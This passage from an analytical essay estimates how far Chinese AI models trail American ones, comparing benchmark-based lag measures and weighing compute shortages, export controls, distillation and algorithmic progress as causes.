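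The US and British governments have both tested Chinese models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Other widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead in user preferences. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026 using a set of tests called LiveBench, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The index in the Kimi comparison comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

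| Measure | Reading | What it compares | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 7 months on average, 2023–2025 | Scores on many benchmarks | Too low, if developers tune models to public tests |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | 4 months, January–May 2026 | The same index | Too low, because it counts a near miss as a match |
| CAISI | 8 months, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | Too high, if the chosen tests favour American models |
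| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months, 2026 | Open-weight models and older closed ones | Too low, if laboratories hold back their best models |
| Stanford | 2.7%, 2026 | Which of two answers users prefer | Too low, because many questions are easy |
| LiveBench | 6%, June 2026 | Average test scores | Depends on how hard the tests are |
| Artificial Analysis | 47 against 65, November 2026 | Average test scores | Depends on which tests it includes |

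### Counting the months

Much of the disagreement between the four-month and eight-month estimates comes from how researchers measure the lag. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. Measured between those release dates, the lag is more than eight months, which agrees with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5.

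Epoch AI counts from a later date, the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one. American models did not move clearly past Kimi K2.6's score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which makes the lag only five months. Epoch AI also accepts a match when the difference between two models could be due to chance, which lowers the average lag for early 2026 to four months. The average rises to six months if the Chinese model must actually score higher.

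Counting from release to release is better for estimating how soon China will have a dangerous capability after an American laboratory develops it, while Epoch AI's method is better for judging how far behind the leader a Chinese laboratory is on a given day.

Uneven release dates also add noise to the measured lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that progress comes in jumps because each laboratory releases a model only every few weeks or months. The measured lag shrinks when a Chinese laboratory releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Headlines from the week of a big Chinese release therefore nearly always understate the average gap.

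Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the lag, though that figure is one writer's estimate.

### Easy tests and small percentages

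The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro roughly matched American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI fixed its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. It could still have favoured subjects in which American models are strong, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency has a political agenda.

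CAISI's results also show how an easy test can hide a large gap. CAISI scores each model on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.7% of the time, a gap of about 4 percentage points. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 76% of the time, a gap of 56 percentage points.

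GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both scored 96% on problems from a university mathematics competition. But GPT-5.5 scored higher on difficult cybersecurity tasks (71% to 32%) and on a private test of abstract reasoning (79% to 46%).

Businessweek ran an even easier test. It asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them produced one that worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. This is useful to someone who needs a website, but a test that nearly every model passes can't show which is most capable. (OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, charged only $4.35, so the low price was not peculiar to Chinese models either.)

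Stanford's 2.7% gap is hard to interpret. It comes from a service where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores has meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing how often one model is predicted to beat another. If the leading model scores about 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that users prefer its answer about 56% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), users prefer the flagship GPT-5 to its much smaller budget version, GPT-5-mini, at about the same rate.

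### The readings of late 2026

Percentage measures of the performance gap changed sharply during 2026. The LiveBench gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June, but was 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28% behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

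These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap grew ninefold in seven weeks. American laboratories had released better models in the meantime. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its index, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, including one for how often a model makes things up.

Estimates in months have been steadier. A joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Some commentators' estimates are well outside this range. The Cipher Brief's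 opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says the gap has shrunk to two or three months, while Tom's Hardware says it could reach nine.

Most of the evidence fits a lag of six to eight months. Counting unreleased American models could add a couple of months. There is no clear trend. The UK institute's figures suggest that the lag shortened between 2025 and 2026. When The Decoder compared CAISI's figures with Artificial Analysis's in the spring, CAISI's suggested that the lag was growing, while Artificial Analysis's showed it roughly constant.

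### A shortage large enough to explain the lag

Epoch AI's estimate, given earlier, is that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74%, according to Just Security.

The shortage is greater at the companies that develop China's leading models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad.

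At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese AI executives named limited computing capacity and American export controls as their main obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. He and others described American computing infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger than China's. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could catch up in three to five years, but he called the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical hurdle.

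These statements carry some weight because they were bad publicity. Zhipu had just sold shares in Hong Kong, and its investors would not have wanted to hear that the gap was growing. But executives also find it easier to blame a chip shortage than their own researchers.

The lag formula from earlier, L = ln k / ln G, gives the delay that a k-fold shortage of compute should cause when effective compute grows G-fold a year.

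| Shortage (k) | Lag if G = 6 | Lag if G = 18 | Lag if G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (national shares) | 13.2 months | 8.2 months | 7.0 months |
| 16 (leading laboratories) | 18.6 months | 11.5 months | 9.8 months |

Every predicted lag in the table is at least seven months, so the chip shortage alone could explain the whole observed lag. With the national shares and G = 18, the predicted lag matches the observed one almost exactly. But the ratio between laboratories is the better guide to the race between leading models, and it implies a longer lag than anyone observes, so it is harder to explain why Chinese models are not further behind. IFP estimates a lag of 13 months for a sixteenfold shortage, which corresponds to a G of about 13.

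### Distillation

IFP's answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model (CNAS 2026), but American laboratories forbid customers from using it to build a competing model.

Chinese companies have done it anyway, on a large scale. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba accounted for about 151 million of them.

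Distillation saves so much compute because it lets a company copy solutions and skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on this and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model.

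Larger models can learn more from distillation. Epoch AI describes another set of DeepSeek experiments in which the original model scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

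IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan, who in 2021 proposed layering controls along the supply chain, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. If distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute, it reduces a sixteenfold shortage to a fourfold one. A fourfold shortage causes a lag of 5.8 months if G = 18, which is close to the observed lag.

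Still, the 6.5-month estimate is weaker than this agreement suggests. IFP based it on few experiments, including DeepSeek's, and the result also depends on the growth rate. With G = 30, a sixteenfold shortage should cause a lag of 9.8 months, which leaves only two to four months for distillation to explain. Anything else that helps Chinese laboratories, such as better engineering, would reduce distillation's share further.

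Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation, or training on the answers of leading models, gives a new model a very good start, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. Distillation also requires chips, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the result depends partly on how much compute the copying company has for training.

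Distillation may soon become much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest answers. Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data as a result, though it expects them to find ways around the new defences. According to ChinaTalk, distillers could still collect data from coding tasks, because the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record every step even if the reasoning is hidden. Chinese dealers also resell access to Claude through foreign proxies.

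If distillation narrows the gap by six months, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027 unless developers get past these defences. But it will be hard to isolate the effect of the defences, because the limit on offshore rental began at almost the same time. Both could contribute to the delays that Moonshot fears and Z.ai has already had.

### Better algorithms

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what AI models can do. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. If algorithms matter more than compute, restricting chips might seem pointless.

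But Kaplan was explaining why models improve over time, not why one country's models are better than another's. If all laboratories learn the same new methods, they all improve and the gap stays the same. Algorithms would close the gap only if they helped Chinese laboratories more than American ones.

Epoch AI doubts that chip shortages give Chinese laboratories an advantage in innovation. Scarcity does push them to find savings, and DeepSeek has invented several widely used techniques. A small laboratory may also risk less compute when it tries an untested method. But Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute for experiments, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models. DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories also publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too.

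Copying a method is faster than inventing it, but still takes months. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing it. DeepSeek was faster with reasoning models, releasing R1 four months after OpenAI released o1. By a speculative Epoch AI estimate, DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute. Even a company that learns a new method immediately must spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader keeps improving.

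Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his other claim, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use more compute than the final training run. If a leading model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, a large Chinese company probably has enough compute for the final run. Meituan used about a tenth of that amount to train LongCat on Chinese chips. But Chinese companies don't have enough compute for all the experiments that come before the final run.

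China's shortage of chips may also contribute indirectly to its disadvantage in talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many work in the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still there in 2025. She attributes this partly to pay and partly to the shortage of compute in China, which leaves researchers less free to try new ideas.

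### How much of the shortage is due to the controls

Even if Chinese models trail because their developers have less compute, the export controls may not be the cause, because Chinese companies also spend less. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, an average of about $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly budget. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they have less revenue to invest.

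The AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made compute 60% more expensive. If they had no other effect, including on these budgets, the ninefold gap in spending and the 60% premium would together produce a nearly 15-fold shortage of compute, close to IFP's figure. With G = 18, the spending gap would account for about nine months of lag and the controls for only two.

The assumption about budgets probably understates the effect of the controls. Chinese companies cannot spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them, and when they saw a chance to buy H20s, they ordered $16 billion worth in a single quarter. A shortage of chips also makes it harder to serve paying customers, so the controls may explain some of the missing revenue. If Chinese laboratories would have had half as much compute as American ones without the controls, then the controls widened the compute gap from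 twofold to sixteenfold and account for 8.6 months of the lag between their models.

The controls therefore add somewhere between two and nine months to the lag, before accounting for distillation. If distillation currently halves the lag the shortage creates, as IFP's figures imply, the controls account for roughly one to four of the six to eight months that researchers observe. The range is wide because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent without the controls.

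Stricter enforcement could add to the delay. 80,000 Hours expects American chips, whether bought legally, smuggled or rented, to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Losing all of them would cut Chinese compute to about a third and add about 4.6 months if G = 18. The actual added delay would be shorter, because no realistic policy would remove every American chip and distillation might offset some of the effect.

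### Why the lag is a poor test of the controls

A small lag does not show that the controls failed. Effective compute has grown so quickly that even a very large shortage delays a laboratory by less than a year, and Chinese laboratories can make up part of that delay by copying. Without the controls, the lag might have been three months, or a Chinese company might have been in the lead. The present lag could be the same whether the controls have had a large effect or almost none.

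A steady lag means only that China's compute shortage is roughly constant. It does not show that export controls worked, because lower Chinese spending could keep the shortage constant without any controls. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap has probably not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not either. This supports the claim that compute matters, but it leaves open whether export controls or lower investment caused the shortage.

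It is hard to tell from the history of the lag how much of it is due to chips. Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, three months after the first broad rule, so it doesn't cover the period before the controls. The lag was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook the original GPT-4. It then shortened, even though BIS had tightened the rules in October 2023. This is weak evidence against the controls, because Chinese companies had bought H800s in large numbers until the rules were tightened and could go on using them for years. They had also been slow to start building large language models, and would have caught up to some extent whatever the rules were.

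The measures of the lag are also too imprecise to detect most policy changes. Halving the compute of every Chinese laboratory would lengthen the lag by only 2.9 months if G = 18, while the published estimates for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, range from four to eight months. A change in the controls that halved China's compute could therefore easily go undetected, particularly if DeepSeek or Moonshot released a good model in the same month.

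### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks measure what one copy of a model can do with a limited number of tokens. CAISI, for example, capped most of its software and cybersecurity tasks at between 500,000 and 1 million weighted tokens. It ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s, so the results don't show how well DeepSeek could serve the model on the chips it has in China. A company with 16 times as much compute can run about 16 times as many copies of an equally good model. The extra copies don't raise the benchmark score, but they matter a great deal to a company that wants thousands of AI agents to write software or search for security flaws.

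The number of users a company can serve also depends on compute. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Demand explains some of this difference, and 80,000 Hours does not separate its effect from that of the chip shortage.

The Cipher Brief article argues that adoption matters more than having the best model, and that China is winning there. It cites more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. American companies use Chinese models too. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

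The controls do little to stop the use of open-weight Chinese models, because an American company can run them on American chips. Downloads of these models also don't show that China has enough compute. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most users need a cloud service, and nearly all suitable clouds run on American chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The chip shortage may matter most in research. SemiAnalysis estimates, cited by Qian, show the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute that went to initial training on large amounts of text falling from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. The share for refining models after that stage, largely by reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. A laboratory that has to concentrate its chips on its current model, as Chinese executives said theirs do, can try fewer ideas for the next one.

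So far, distillation and published research have made up for some of those missing experiments. Both may help less if AI systems take over more of the research. Epoch AI warns that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.
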